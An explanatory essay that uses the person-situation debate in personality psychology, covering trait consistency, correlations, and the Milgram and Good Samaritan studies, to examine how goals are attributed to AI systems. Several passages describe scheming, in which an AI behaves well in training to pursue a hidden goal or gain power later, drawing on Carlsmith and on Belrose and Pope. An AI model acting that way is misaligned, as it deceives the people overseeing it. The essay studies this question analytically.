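# The person-situation debate in personality psychology as a precedent for attributing goals to AI systems

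## What was the person-situation debate, and what has it to do with AI goals?

The person-situation debate was a dispute among psychologists over how far people's behaviour comes from their lasting characteristics and how far it comes from their circumstances. Roberts and Yoon (2022) define it similarly. For example, a boy might copy his neighbour's answers in an arithmetic test but never take money that isn't his, despite many chances. His teacher has reason to call him dishonest, and the shopkeeper who leaves him alone with the till has reason to disagree. Both have judged what they saw correctly, but "dishonest" describes the boy in general, so anyone who calls him that because of the test is also predicting how he will behave at the till.

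A trait is a lasting tendency, stronger in some people than others, to think, feel or act in a certain way. Traits are one kind of disposition, which is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. For example, glass breaks when something hits it, and a shy person goes quiet among strangers. The situation is the set of circumstances in which someone acts, including the place, the other people present and what there is to gain or lose. Honesty is supposed to be a global trait, meaning one that appears across many kinds of situation. A local trait, such as honesty in tests, appears in only one narrow kind.

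*Persons, behaviors and situations* (Funder, 2009) argues that limiting a trait to particular situations, as in calling the boy dishonest in tests, makes it explain less. Its example is Mary, who is dominant at work but not at home, and who at home gives way to her husband about dinner but not about money. Each narrower description of Mary is more accurate than the last but explains less, and there is no obvious place to stop. If someone has many friends, an observer who infers that she is extraverted can also predict that she likes her music loud, though that might be wrong. Inferring only that someone who dominates business meetings tends to dominate business meetings tells the observer almost nothing.

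"Consistent" also covers two things. Temporal stability is the degree to which people keep their rank order on a behaviour when the same kind of situation recurs, and cross-situational consistency is the degree to which they keep it from one kind of situation to another. Suppose a teacher ranks thirty children by how much they copy in Monday's arithmetic test and ranks them again on Friday. If the two lists match, copying in tests is temporally stable in that class. If the teacher then ranks the same children by how often they take coins from an open drawer, and this list looks nothing like the others, dishonesty has little cross-situational consistency. A class can easily have a lot of temporal stability and very little cross-situational consistency. *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* (Mischel, 2004) reports this combination for conscientiousness among college students.

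Both definitions concern rank order, so someone who believes in traits doesn't have to claim that people act the same way everywhere. Almost everybody talks more at a party than in the queue at a motor-vehicle office. Funder makes this point in his textbook (*The Person-Situation Debate*, W. W. Norton) and adds that the most talkative person at the party will probably be the most talkative in the queue too. Fleeson (2004), in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate*, says close to the opposite about a party and a seminar, where he thinks the biggest talkers at one are unlikely to be the biggest talkers at the other. They disagree about how much of the rank order stays the same between situations, which psychologists measure with a correlation.

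### How to read a correlation

The correlation coefficient, written r, runs from −1 to +1. To compute it for the thirty children, one expresses each child's two scores as distances above or below the class average, measured in standard deviations (the usual measure of spread), then multiplies the two distances and averages the products over the class. If children who are above average on one measure tend to be above average on the other, most of the products are positive and so is r. If the two measures have no straight-line relation, the positive and negative products cancel and r is near zero. A negative r means that high scores on one measure tend to go with low scores on the other. Because r describes a group, it can't be computed for a single child.

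Researchers often square the correlation, r, to get the share of variance explained, where variance is the average squared distance of scores from their mean. If r is .30, r² is .09, so predicting the second score from the first with the best straight line cuts the average squared error by 9 per cent compared with guessing the mean for everybody. That makes a correlation of .30 sound close to useless, and much of the debate was about whether it is.

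In *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, Funder and Ozer (2019) call squaring r misleading. Rosenthal (1990) makes the same complaint, using a trial of aspirin among physicians in which r was .034 and r² was .0011. He notes that results of that size are not at all unusual in biomedical research.

Rosenthal and Rubin (1982), in *A Simple, General Purpose Display of Magnitude of Experimental Effect*, proposed a more concrete reading, the binomial effect size display. It turns r into a two-by-two table in which every row and every column adds up to 100, and in which r is the difference between the two groups' rates. One group's rate is therefore 50 per cent plus half of r, and the other's is 50 per cent minus half of r. Suppose that 200 children fill in a questionnaire about honesty, that half of them come out as high on dishonesty, that half of them later cheat in a test, and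 that the correlation between the two is .30:

| Questionnaire result | Cheats in the test | Does not cheat |
|---|---|---|
| High on dishonesty | 65 | 35 |
| Low on dishonesty | 35 | 65 |

A teacher who predicts that high scorers will cheat and low scorers will not is right 65 times in 100, compared with 50 for a coin toss. The table reproduces the correlation, since (65 × 65 − 35 × 35) / (100 × 100) = .30. At r = .40 the teacher is right 70 times in 100. Rosenthal and Rubin's example is psychotherapy, whose average effect of .32 "explains" only 10 per cent of the variance but corresponds to raising the success rate from 34 to 66 per cent.

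The display exaggerates the effect in some conditions. Thompson and Schumacker (1997) object that it suits only outcomes that fall into two categories, and that it badly distorts the effect when the overall rate is far from 50 per cent. If only 10 per cent of the children cheat, for example, a correlation of .30 means that 19 per cent of the high scorers cheat and 1 per cent of the low scorers, a gap of 18 points, not the 30 that the display would show. The gap is also smaller when the scores are graded. If two measures jointly follow the bell curve and each is cut at its median, the share of people who fall in the same half on both is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, or about 60 in 100 for r = .30. So "65 against 35" is a conventional way to picture a correlation of .30 and slightly overstates it, but it still gives a much more accurate impression of the practical effect than "9 per cent" does.

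For comparison, Funder's textbook gives a correlation of −.34 between a weather station's height above sea level and its average daily temperature. Mountains are generally colder than valleys, but altitude alone isn't enough to predict with much confidence which of two stations is colder.

### The course of the debate

Before 1968, on Mischel's account, most personality researchers assumed that traits correspond directly to behaviour, so that a more conscientious person should act more conscientiously than others across many kinds of situation. His book *Personality and Assessment*, published that year, reviewed the evidence and reported that questionnaire measures of personality usually correlated with behaviour at only .20 to .30, a figure he named the "personality coefficient". Mischel (2009) recalls that a psychology journal dismissed the book in a short back-page review titled "Personality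 Unvanquished", and that the debate broke out within a year. Many personality psychologists thought he was trying to bury their field. Others, mostly social psychologists, took up situationism, the view that situations explain behaviour better than broad traits do, and some concluded that everyday judgements of character are mistaken. The two camps spent the 1970s and early 1980s arguing over whether traits or situations accounted for more of the variance in behaviour, which Mischel calls futile. A partial settlement followed. Fleeson says both sides were right, because traits predict little about what a person will do at a given moment but a great deal about how that person acts on average over weeks. Funder leans more towards the trait side, holding that traits are real and important and that the debate ended as a serious scientific conversation decades ago. But psychologists never fully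 agreed on how to treat the variation in a person's behaviour across situations. Some average it away as noise, while interactionists, who hold that behaviour depends on how a particular person responds to a particular situation, consider it part of personality.

### The question about AI

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. A training procedure, usually some form of stochastic gradient descent, changes those numbers in small steps so that the network's outputs score better. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour line by line, so if the trained network has a goal, people have to infer it from what the network does or what they find inside it, much as the teacher and the shopkeeper have to infer the boy's character.

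The inference matters most for scheming, which means behaving well in training or testing to pursue a hidden goal later. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, defines it more narrowly as performing well in training specifically to gain power later, for the system itself or for other AI systems. He lists three requirements. The system has to understand that it is in training and what the training rewards. It has to care about consequences beyond the "episode", the stretch of time over which training pushes it to optimise. And it has to conclude that scoring well now will bring power later. Carlsmith gave a gut estimate of about 25 per cent for the chance of scheming in a goal-directed system that is somewhat more capable than humans, aware of its own situation and trained by the standard methods of the time.

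In this story, a schemer is helpful while helpfulness serves its plan and stops when a better opportunity comes along, and a constant goal is supposed to explain both. The goal therefore has to explain more than dishonesty did in the boy's case. Inconsistent behaviour counts against calling the boy dishonest, but someone who suspects scheming expects such behaviour and explains it by a goal that stays the same.

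Carlsmith openly assumes that the systems he discusses will keep pursuing the goal he attributes to them in circumstances unlike their training, so that a system that learned to seek gold coins will still seek them somewhere new. He sees a risk in this assumption, and names confusion about goal-directedness as one of his top candidates for where thinking about AI alignment, the effort to give AI systems the aims that people intend, may have gone wrong.

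Carlsmith also describes a picture of the mind that often accompanies this assumption. Some analyses, he writes, treat a system as if it had a "goal slot" and a separate engine for achieving goals, made up of a world model, means-end reasoning and other skills. If the goal in the slot changes, the same engine smoothly pursues the new one. Carlsmith calls such a system cleanly goal-directed. In a messily goal-directed system, apparent goal-pursuit comes from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires that particular circumstances set off, and there is no sharp line between the system's goals and its capabilities. He doubts that humans have a clean slot. A person may not want a biscuit until he walks past the jar, and may then reach for one without having decided to. Carlsmith thinks messiness is quite likely in AI systems too, but he does not find this reassuring, since messy humans also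 seek power.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, named the two positions goal realism and goal reductionism. Goal realism is the view that a system's goal is an underlying fact that explains its behaviour. Goal reductionism is the view that talk of a system's goal only summarises patterns in its behaviour. On this view, the system has learned many heuristics that different contexts activate, and people may or may not find it convenient to describe the result as a goal. Suppose a program reaches the coin in every maze it has trained on. A realist would say that it turns left because its goal is to reach the coin, and that it will look for the coin in a new maze. A reductionist would say that it has learned habits that lead to the coin in the training mazes, and that its behaviour in a new maze depends on which of those habits the maze triggers.

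Belrose and Pope drew the distinction while attacking a particular argument for expecting scheming. According to this argument, many long-term goals would give a system reason to behave well in training, while only a few specific goals would make it behave well without scheming, so we should expect training to produce a schemer. Belrose and Pope reply that the same kind of counting would lead us to expect networks to memorise their training examples and fail on new ones, because far more of the possible networks fail than succeed. Yet trained networks, they point out, mostly succeed. They then consider a defence based on the philosopher Michael Huemer's principle that we may assign equal probability to possibilities only when they concern whatever is most fundamental in the explanation. If goals were more fundamental than behaviour, counting goals might be legitimate even though counting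 behaviours is not. Belrose and Pope reject Huemer's principle, but they also argue against goal realism so that the defence would fail even if the principle were true.

Both positions have supporters. Belrose and Pope count Daniel Dennett and Paul and Patricia Churchland among the philosophers who favour some form of reductionism. Carlsmith observes that much of the writing on AI risk attributes goals in a sense strong enough to support talk of strategy and concealment. Researchers can record how a network behaves across contexts without choosing between these positions.

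Comparing this dispute to the one in personality psychology is an inference rather than a finding of either field, but in both, people disagree over whether a word for an inner tendency is useful when behaviour changes with context. To be useful, "dishonest" has to help the shopkeeper predict what someone will do at the till, just as "wants the coin" has to help an engineer predict what an AI system will do in the next maze.

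## What did Mischel's review find, and what did he conclude?

In *Personality and Assessment*, Mischel reviewed some forty years of research. Most of it relied on questionnaires, so the few studies that recorded what people actually did mattered a great deal. Two of the most important date from the 1920s and concern children.

### Cheating at school, talking at camp

In *Studies in Deceit* (1928), Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May described giving nearly 11,000 schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal without any apparent risk. In one classroom test, the researchers secretly copied the children's answers, then returned the papers with a key so that the children could mark their own work. Any changed answer showed that the child had cheated. In another, the children had to put marks inside small circles with their eyes shut, which is so hard that a very good score meant they had peeked. Outside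 lessons, the children reported their own results in athletic contests, took a word test at home that they were supposed to do without help, and worked on a puzzle in a box that also held a coin, which they could return or keep.

The average correlation between different kinds of test was about .23. On Rosenthal and Rubin's display, someone who knows whether a child cheated in one way would guess correctly about 62 times in 100 whether the child cheats in another. Children behaved much more consistently within a single kind of test. Copying from a key in one general-information test correlated close to .80 with copying from a key in a parallel test about half a year later, which on the same display means guessing correctly 90 times in 100. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is a collection of specific responses to specific situations, not a unified trait that children have.

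The tests also differed in how much each child stood to gain by cheating. A child who is good at arithmetic gains little by copying the answers, but may still want to exaggerate how far he can jump. The low correlation may partly reflect these differences. Each test also recorded a single act on a single day, so it was a noisy measure of any lasting trait. Seymour Epstein later relied on this second point when he replied to Mischel that psychologists should average over many occasions.

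In a much smaller study in 1929, Theodore Newcomb followed his subjects more closely. He observed 51 boys in 21 situations at a summer camp to find out whether the outgoing ones were outgoing everywhere. He collected daily records of behavior, such as how much a boy talked at table and what share of the time he worked or played alone. The average correlation across situations was only about .14, and the most common value was around zero. Mischel recounts that the result shocked Newcomb and eventually led him to leave personality research for social psychology. Other researchers ran similar studies for the next fifty years or more and found much the same.

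### The personality coefficient

In the passage that Funder reprints, Mischel used "personality coefficient" only for the correlations of .20 to .30 between a questionnaire and something measured by other means. He excluded correlations between two questionnaires, which he acknowledged are often much higher, unsurprisingly, since the same person often fills in both with the same picture of himself and the same habits of answering. The .23 and .14 are not personality coefficients either, although they are easy to confuse with them.

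The correlation between questionnaire answers and behaviour depends on how accurate the questionnaire is, as well as on how consistently people behave. If children who cheat and children who don't all write that they never cheat, their answers can't predict who will cheat, even if each child behaves the same way in every situation. Correlating one behaviour with another avoids this problem, but each behaviour is a single act that depends on luck, mood and ability as well as on honesty.

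Two acts can correlate weakly with each other even when each correlates more strongly with a trait. Suppose that two kinds of cheating have only a general tendency to be dishonest in common, and that each correlates .48 with that tendency. The correlation between them is then .48 × .48, or .23, which is Hartshorne and May's average. A perfect measure of the tendency would correlate .48 with either kind of cheating, and a questionnaire that correlates .60 with the tendency would correlate .60 × .48, or .29, which is within Mischel's range. So the same children could produce both figures. Similarly, we would see Newcomb's .14 if a general tendency to be outgoing correlated .37 with each behaviour. This doesn't prove that such tendencies exist, but it does mean that a correlation of .14 between two acts is weaker evidence against a trait than a correlation of .14 between a trait and an act would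 be.

Psychologists soon treated Mischel's .30 as an upper limit, which Richard Nisbett raised to .40 in 1980. Funder, citing work by Ahadi and Diener, answers that a correlation in this range is about as high as we should expect if behaviour has several causes. For example, if ten independent causes contribute equally to an act, each correlates 1/√10, or about .32, with it. Funder also notes that Mischel himself remarked on how little data there was to test his claim, because so few personality researchers had measured behaviour.

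### Four claims and an exemption

Mischel's complaint about prediction was partly practical. Clinicians were using trait scores to make decisions about individual patients, and he thought the scores were too weak a guide to what a particular patient would do. According to *Consistency Within and Across Situations*, a chapter on psychological measurement, he wanted psychologists to measure behaviour in specific situations and to stop treating test answers as signs of a hidden process that could predict it. On this view, if we want to know whether a boy will take money from a till, we should watch him near one. Donald Peterson reached a similar conclusion in another 1968 book, *The Clinical Study of Social Behavior*, and thought clinicians would have to develop entirely new methods.

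Mischel also argued that some of the stability people see in one another comes from the observer. At Newcomb's camp, for example, behaviours that supposedly belonged to the same trait correlated at about .49 when counsellors rated the boys from memory, compared with .14 in the daily records. The counsellors seem to have filled in what they hadn't noticed with what they expected of a boy of that type. In 1966 Frank Passini and Warren Norman asked students who had spent less than fifteen minutes together, without talking, to rate each other's personalities. The ratings fell into the same five broad groups as ratings by people who knew each other well. The students can't have learned that pattern from one another's behaviour in that time, so at least some of it must come from shared ideas about which qualities go together. But people can share those ideas and still be right about who is more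 talkative, so the result doesn't show that judgements of particular people are wrong.

He also wrote that what people do in any situation or on any test "can be affected, often quite readily, by many stimulus conditions". Peterson's evidence included the Rorschach test, in which people say what they see in inkblots and a psychologist interprets the answers. People gave different numbers and kinds of responses depending on whether the examiner was friendly or distant, so a test meant to reveal the patient's personality was also measuring the examiner's manner.

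The "situation" in this claim includes the meaning that a stimulus has acquired for the person who meets it, which Mischel (1968) stressed, as well as the physical surroundings. If two children sit the same test in the same room, but one is afraid of her father's reaction to a low mark and the other is indifferent, their situations differ in a way that matters for whether they copy. The claim also needs its own evidence. If a questionnaire explains 9 per cent of the variance in cheating, the other 91 per cent can't all be attributed to the situation, because it also includes measurement error, other traits, and the ways in which particular children react to particular tests.

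The debate started mainly because Mischel claimed that people's rank order changes so much between situations that broad traits can't produce their behaviour. He wrote that nobody had demonstrated highly general consistencies in behaviour, and that the idea of traits as broad dispositions to respond was therefore "untenable". This conclusion follows from the correlations only if traits correspond directly to behaviour, as was commonly assumed before 1968. If traits influence behaviour only slightly on each occasion, we should expect low correlations between single acts.

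*Consistency Within and Across Situations* reports that Mischel did find cross-situational consistency in behaviour that depends on cognitive abilities. A child who does well in one kind of reasoning test tends to do well in others, and psychologists had modelled their personality tests on intelligence tests in the hope of finding similar consistency. This exception shows that the method could detect broad consistency where it existed. Mischel's review also gave no reason to doubt that people behave the same way when a situation recurs, and Hartshorne and May's figures for copying suggest that they do.

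### What Mischel says he meant

In his 2004 retrospective, Mischel recalls a student telling him that a state licensing examination in psychology had asked which psychologist does not believe in personality, and that the correct answer was Mischel. He then looked up the conclusions of his 1968 book, where he had called global traits "excessively crude, gross units", and says he would not change them. He accepts the exam's answer if "personality" means describing people with broad adjectives that don't mention situations.

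Mischel objects to the conclusion that people have no lasting character. He says the main message of his 1968 book was that psychologists have to include the situation when they describe and assess a person. Readers on both sides assumed that the more the situation explained, the less the person could, and he thinks this assumption caused the whole quarrel. He also thinks that adapting one's behaviour to the circumstances is often a skill. Someone who is equally blunt with a grieving friend and a dishonest salesman is more consistent than someone who can tell the two apart, but not better adjusted. Mischel had already made this point in the book's conclusions, where he criticised trait descriptions for missing people's ability to discriminate between situations and to regulate themselves. In 2009 he again set out what he thought the book had and had not said, and presented his later theory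 of how people process situations as a way to resolve the problems the book had raised.

His own account is fair to the book, though it may understate how far the book went. One of several readings Funder offers is similar, that Mischel attacked global traits and not traits of every kind. But "untenable" is a strong word, and Mischel admits that the alternatives were only beginning to emerge in 1968. A reader could easily finish the book with a clear idea of what was wrong with traits but little sense of what should replace them. Stronger versions still circulate. An article in The Conversation cites a prominent behavioural economist who credited Mischel with showing that there is "no such thing as a stable personality trait", which goes well beyond the book. According to the same article, Mischel himself revived situationism in 2016, on a public-radio podcast episode called "The Personality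 Myth". If that is right, he shares the blame for the misreading with his critics.

### The Carleton study

In the early 1980s Mischel and Philip Peake tried to measure consistency more carefully, with 63 students at Carleton College in Minnesota. Earlier researchers had decided for themselves what counted as honest or outgoing, which left open the objection that their subjects saw things differently. Mischel and Peake therefore asked Carleton undergraduates which behaviours showed conscientiousness at college, and in which settings. They ended up with nineteen measures, including attendance at lectures, punctuality with assignments, the thoroughness of lecture notes and the tidiness of the student's room. Observers recorded these repeatedly over the semester in classrooms, dormitories and the library. The study also covered friendliness, but its results for conscientiousness are the better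 known:

| Average correlation | Between single occasions | After averaging over occasions |
|---|---|---|
| Same behaviour, repeated (temporal stability) | .29 | .65 |
| Different conscientious behaviours (cross-situational consistency) | .08 | .13 |

Epstein had recommended averaging over occasions, and this worked well for temporal stability. A student whose notes were thorough in one part of the semester usually took thorough notes in another. Averaging did very little for cross-situational consistency. Random error can't account for all of the gap between .65 and .13. If .65 is roughly the reliability of the averaged measures, the usual correction for unreliability divides .13 by .65 and gives .20, so even with perfect measurement these behaviours would be only weakly related.

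The choice of behaviours may be part of the reason. Keeping a tidy room and handing in an essay on time both sound conscientious, but a student might neglect her room because she is working on the essay. Anyone who thinks conscientiousness at college is mainly about work would drop the room from the list and probably get a higher average. The figure of .13 therefore describes conscientiousness as these undergraduates understood it. Mischel and Peake had a good reason for using that definition, because they were asking why ordinary people find one another consistent when researchers don't.

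They called this puzzle the consistency paradox and explained it through the students' judgements of their own consistency. According to Mischel, these judgements were strongly related to how stable a student's behaviour was within the same kind of situation, and unrelated to how much it varied between kinds. Mischel and Peake found the connection mainly in behaviours that students considered typical of conscientiousness. Someone who never misses a lecture thinks of herself as conscientious, and the state of her room hardly affects that opinion. She has noticed a real regularity but described it too broadly. We are likely to make the same mistake about other people, because we usually meet them in the same few places. The boy's teacher sees him cheat on test after test and understandably becomes sure that he is dishonest, although the later tests give her no more evidence than the first about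 how he would behave at the till.

An engineer could make the same mistake about the program that reaches the coin, although Mischel and Peake weren't writing about machines. A thousand successes in mazes of one design are strong evidence of temporal stability. Another thousand in the same kind of maze would make her more confident, but they would be little evidence of how the program would do in a maze of another design.

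### How the four claims have fared

In 2009, Brent Roberts reviewed Mischel's criticisms and judged that later research had refuted three of them: that traits predict behaviour weakly, that their stability is largely a product of the observer's perception, and that situations influence behaviour more than traits do. He thought the fourth, that behaviour is not very consistent across situations, was partly right.

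*Consistency Within and Across Situations* includes some of the evidence on stability. West and Graziano's 1989 review found substantial long-term stability of personality in both children and adults, with scores at one time typically accounting for about 25 per cent of the variance in scores at another, a correlation of about .50. Staw and Ross followed 5,000 middle-aged men and found that their job satisfaction stayed stable even when they changed employer and occupation. The men rated their own satisfaction each time, however, so their opinion of their work may be more stable than their behaviour. This objection is much less convincing against Funder and Colvin, who watched 140 undergraduates and found that their behaviour was consistent between the laboratory and real life, though more so for some behaviours than for others.

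Funder points to evidence that traits predict both important life outcomes and specific acts in the laboratory. He adds that correlations of the size Mischel dismissed are comparable to the effects in some of social psychology's best-known demonstrations of the power of the situation. This counts against the view that situations influence behavior much more than traits do, though single acts remain hard to predict.

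Mischel's observation that behavior has low consistency across situations has held up better than the conclusion he drew from it. Psychologists on both sides now accept that correlations between single acts in different kinds of situation are low, though usually above zero. In a large group, children who copy in tests will therefore be somewhat more likely than others to take money, but predictions about a particular child will often be wrong. Whether such small correlations can come from a broad trait depends on what happens when researchers average behavior across many different situations as well as over repeated occasions of the same one.

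## Do situational experiments show that people lack character?

Hartshorne, May and Newcomb observed the same children in several situations and checked whether their rank order stayed the same. Social psychologists, by contrast, usually changed one feature of a situation, randomly assigned people to different versions, and compared the groups' averages. Small changes sometimes had large effects, and around 2000 the philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris used these experiments to argue that most people do not have traits such as compassion.

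### Shocks, a slumped stranger and a dime

In *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, Milgram (1963) recruited 40 men from the New Haven area for what he told them was a study of memory at Yale. A rigged draw always made the recruit the "teacher" and a friendly accountant, who secretly worked for Milgram, the "learner". The teacher saw the accountant strapped into a chair, felt a sample shock of 45 volts, and then sat in the next room at a machine with 30 switches, marked from 15 to 450 volts. He had to press the next switch up for every wrong answer. The accountant received no shocks, but at 300 volts he pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts, then went silent. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter used up to four set phrases, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on".

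All 40 men in Milgram's experiment went to 300 volts, and 26 of them, or 65 per cent, went on to 450. Milgram had described the experiment beforehand to fourteen Yale psychology students, who predicted on average that 1.2 per cent would go that far. Many of the men sweated, trembled and stuttered, and 14 laughed nervously.

Every man faced the same situation in this experiment, which is often cited as proof of the power of situations, and the result is surprising only in comparison with the forecast. Nobody refused up to 300 volts, so no personality test could have predicted who would. Beyond that point 26 men obeyed and 14 refused under the same instructions, so the difference between them came from the men themselves, from how they understood what was happening, or from chance. Milgram varied the situation in later versions. In one, two experimenters gave contradictory orders at 150 volts,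 and participants stopped there or one switch later, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016). This suggests that the men who obeyed had no general wish to hurt anyone.

Ethical rules now prevent psychologists from repeating the experiment in full. Jerry Burger ran a partial replication in 2009 that stopped at 150 volts, and Info Nexus' *The Milgram Obedience Experiment* gives his obedience rate as about 70 per cent. That supports the claim that most people will start to obey, but it doesn't show how many would have gone on to 450 volts.

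Criticism from the archives is more damaging. Milgram wrote that, with few exceptions, his subjects believed the shocks were real, and they rated the pain of the last ones at 13.42 on a 14-point scale. Gina Perry studied the recordings and papers at Yale for her book *Behind the Shock Machine*. She reported that many participants doubted the shocks were real, and that in some sessions the experimenter went well beyond the four phrases to keep people going. Participants who suspected a trick revealed little about their compassion by pressing the switch. And if the experimenter improvised, the participants in those sessions were under more pressure than the published procedure suggests.

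Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, took their design from the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a priest and a Levite pass an injured man and a Samaritan stops. They suspected that the priest and the Levite were busier. Their subjects were 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary. Each prepared a short talk, either on the parable or on jobs for seminary graduates, and walked to another building to record it. On the way he passed a man slumped in a doorway with his eyes shut, who coughed twice and groaned. The students differed in how much of a hurry they were in. The paper gives percentages, and its averages imply the following head counts:

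| What the assistant told the student | Students | Offered help |
|---|---|---|
| He had a few minutes to spare | 8 | 5 (63%) |
| They were ready for him | 22 | 10 (45%) |
| He was late | 10 | 1 (10%) |

The correlation between hurry and helping was −.37, but the sample was small, and the famous 10 per cent is one student out of ten. The 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well) runs from roughly −.07 to −.61, so the effect of hurry could be anywhere from very small to large.

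Of the students who were about to speak on the Good Samaritan, 53 per cent helped, compared with 29 per cent of those who were going to talk about jobs. People who retell the study usually say the topic made no difference. The gap was not statistically significant, but a study of this size could easily miss a real effect. Likewise, none of the three measures of religiosity correlated with whether a student helped, but a sample of 40 would miss a true correlation of .30 about half the time. The questionnaires were also a rather indirect measure of compassion, since they covered kinds of religious belief.

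Religiosity did correlate with how the 16 helpers behaved. Students for whom religion was a search for meaning tended to accept the man's assurance that he was all right, whereas strongly orthodox students more often refused to leave him. Darley and Batson suggested that the situation largely controls the instant decision to stop, while personality can have more influence on the kind of help given. But they formed this idea after seeing the results, and 16 people are too few to test it. Such a small study needs repeating. FORRT's *Studies published in the 1970s*, a list from an online atlas of replication attempts, has no entry for the experiment, although the atlas may have missed a replication.

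Alice Isen and Paula Levin ran the simplest of the three experiments in 1972. They left a dime in the coin-return slot of a public telephone for some callers to find, and then a stranger dropped an armload of papers nearby. Of the callers who found a dime, 88 per cent helped pick up the papers, compared with 4 per cent of those who found none.

That gap of 84 points corresponds to a correlation of about .84, which is far too large to take at face value. In 2003, Richard, Bond and Stokes-Zoota compiled a century of results in social psychology and put the average correlation between good mood and helping at .26. Levin and Isen published a follow-up in 1975, in which people who had found a dime came across an apparently lost letter. Weyant and Clark tried to replicate it, but FORRT's *Further Studies on the Effect of Feeling Good on Helping* records that people who found a dime mailed the letter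 no more often than people who didn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions problems replicating the original experiment, but adds that many other studies found that mood affects helping. Good mood therefore probably makes people somewhat more helpful, but a dime is very unlikely to turn almost everybody from unhelpful to helpful.

### The argument against character

Harman and Doris directed their argument at virtue ethics, an approach going back to Aristotle that puts good character at the centre of morality. It runs roughly as follows:

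1. Virtue ethics assumes that many people have global traits, such as compassion, which explain how they act.
2. Someone with a global trait shows it reliably across many kinds of relevant situation, including unfavourable ones.
3. In the experiments, features of the situation that hardly matter morally determine whether most people help or harm.
4. So most people do not have the global traits that virtue ethics assumes.

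They focused on compassion because psychologists had studied helping much more than other moral behaviour, and they expected similar results for the other virtues. Their argument is that a compassionate person would pick up a stranger's papers whether or not she had just found a dime. It does not depend on people behaving badly, and most callers who found a dime did help.

The quality of the dime study therefore matters, because it is the only one of the three in which the feature that changed people's behaviour was plainly trivial. An order from a scientist isn't trivial to the man who receives it, and a student who hurries because people are waiting for him has a moral reason to keep walking. The dime study fits the third premise best, but its numbers are also the hardest to believe. A moderate effect of mood still supports the premise, but much less strongly than a difference between 88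 percent and 4 percent.

Harman stated the conclusion more strongly, writing in 1999 that "it may even be the case that there is no such thing as character", a claim he qualified ten years later. Experiments on helping can't support such a broad claim. They test whether people act compassionately across different situations, so even a perfect experiment wouldn't show whether a particular person always behaves the same way when a situation recurs.

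Doris (2002), in *Character and Consistency*, a chapter of his book *Lack of Character*, accepts that people have local traits, which may be extremely narrow. The same person might help every time in one situation and never in another that looks surprisingly similar. Doris also concedes that a few people may be fully virtuous or vicious. In his view, most of us seem consistent mainly because we keep facing the same kinds of situation.

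Doris expects a person with a trait to show it in relevant conditions with a probability "markedly above chance", not every time. He gives most weight to situations that make the behaviour difficult, since being talkative where everybody is talkative is little evidence of extraversion. He thinks people fall well short of what we expect when we call someone compassionate or honest.

In 1998 Doris presented this as a serious empirical problem for virtue ethics. By 2002 he seemed more concerned with the theory's practical value, since an account of how virtuous people live is of little use to people who won't become virtuous.

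### One act from each person

The situational experiments recorded a single act from each subject. Westra points out in *Getting to know you* that studies like Milgram's and Darley and Batson's report averages over groups, so they can't measure how consistently any individual behaves.

Suppose every seminarian has some degree of compassion and stops whenever it outweighs the pressure to be on time. In every 100 students, 10 would stop even when late, another 53 would stop only with time to spare, and 37 would not stop in either case. Hurry would then reduce helping from 63 to 10 per cent, just as in the experiment, yet the most compassionate students would be the most helpful in both conditions. The same percentages could equally come from students with no lasting differences in compassion. We therefore can't learn from the experiment whether the students' rank order changes between situations.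 That requires studies that follow the same people across situations, like the ones on cheating and on summer camp.

This objection is conclusive if the claim is about traits in the psychologist's sense, which only require some people to be more compassionate than others. It is weaker against Doris, because virtue requires more than being kinder than other people. If every late student had had at least an even chance of stopping, the probability that one or none of the ten would stop would be only about 1 per cent. So, taking the result at face value, at least some of these students, and probably most, were not reliably disposed to stop when they were late. But compassion covers many situations, and a person who walks past a stranger in an alley may sit up all night with a sick friend.

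Darley and Batson could only compare different people, but an engineer can run copies of the same AI system with and without an irrelevant change and see whether its behaviour differs. Researchers have done this by adding morally irrelevant distractions to problems they give language models.

### What the subjects thought was happening

Critics such as Gopal Sreenivasan and Rachana Kamtekar argue that the experiments provide little evidence about character if the subjects understood the situation differently from the experimenter. Kamtekar reasons that virtue, as Aristotle conceived it, includes both judging a situation well and acting well in it. We should therefore assess people's consistency by their own values, plans and view of the circumstances, since behavior that looks inconsistent to an observer may make sense to the person doing it.

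The seminarians provide some support for this. In interviews afterwards, almost all of them recalled the man as possibly needing help, but many of those in a hurry had not realised this as they passed him. Others seem to have decided not to stop, and arrived looking anxious. They were hurrying because the experimenter was relying on them, so they had obligations to both the experimenter and the man. Darley and Batson attributed the failure to stop to "Conflict, rather than callousness".

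Other philosophers suggest that compassion competes with a second virtue, such as obedience in Milgram's laboratory. This explanation is reasonably convincing for a student who is expected somewhere, but much less so for a man who keeps pressing switches after the person in the next room has gone silent. Obedience may have outweighed his compassion, but if virtue includes good judgement, as Kamtekar says, a man who gets his priorities that badly wrong does not have much virtue.

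If we can always find a value or belief that makes a person's behaviour consistent, no behaviour could ever show that the person lacks a trait. Doris makes this complaint about the psychologist Gordon Allport, who held that even habits inconsistent with a trait do not disprove it. To test claims about construal, researchers would have to find out how people see the situations before observing what they do. Mischel and Peake did part of this by letting students choose which behaviours counted as conscientious, and they still found little consistency across situations.

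Construal can also explain bad behaviour without excusing it. Bibb Latané and Judith Rodin had people overhear a woman who seemed to fall and hurt herself in the next room. Of the people who were alone, 70 per cent went to help, compared with only 7 per cent of those sitting with a stranger who did nothing. The psychologists John Sabini and Maury Silver, who replied to Harman and Doris in 2005, think that people in such experiments are confused and afraid of embarrassing themselves, and don't realise how strongly this fear affects them. On this account, the passive stranger affects people because they already have this fear, which is a lasting disposition and arguably part of their character, though hardly a virtue.

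People may also behave differently outside the laboratory. Richard Philpot and colleagues studied 219 security-camera recordings of public conflicts in the Netherlands, South Africa and the United Kingdom, and found that at least one bystander intervened in 90.9 per cent of them. On average, each scene had about 16 bystanders, of whom fewer than four stepped in. A victim can usually expect help from somebody, but the recordings don't show that compassion is common, because most bystanders did nothing.

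### Rare virtues and mixed traits

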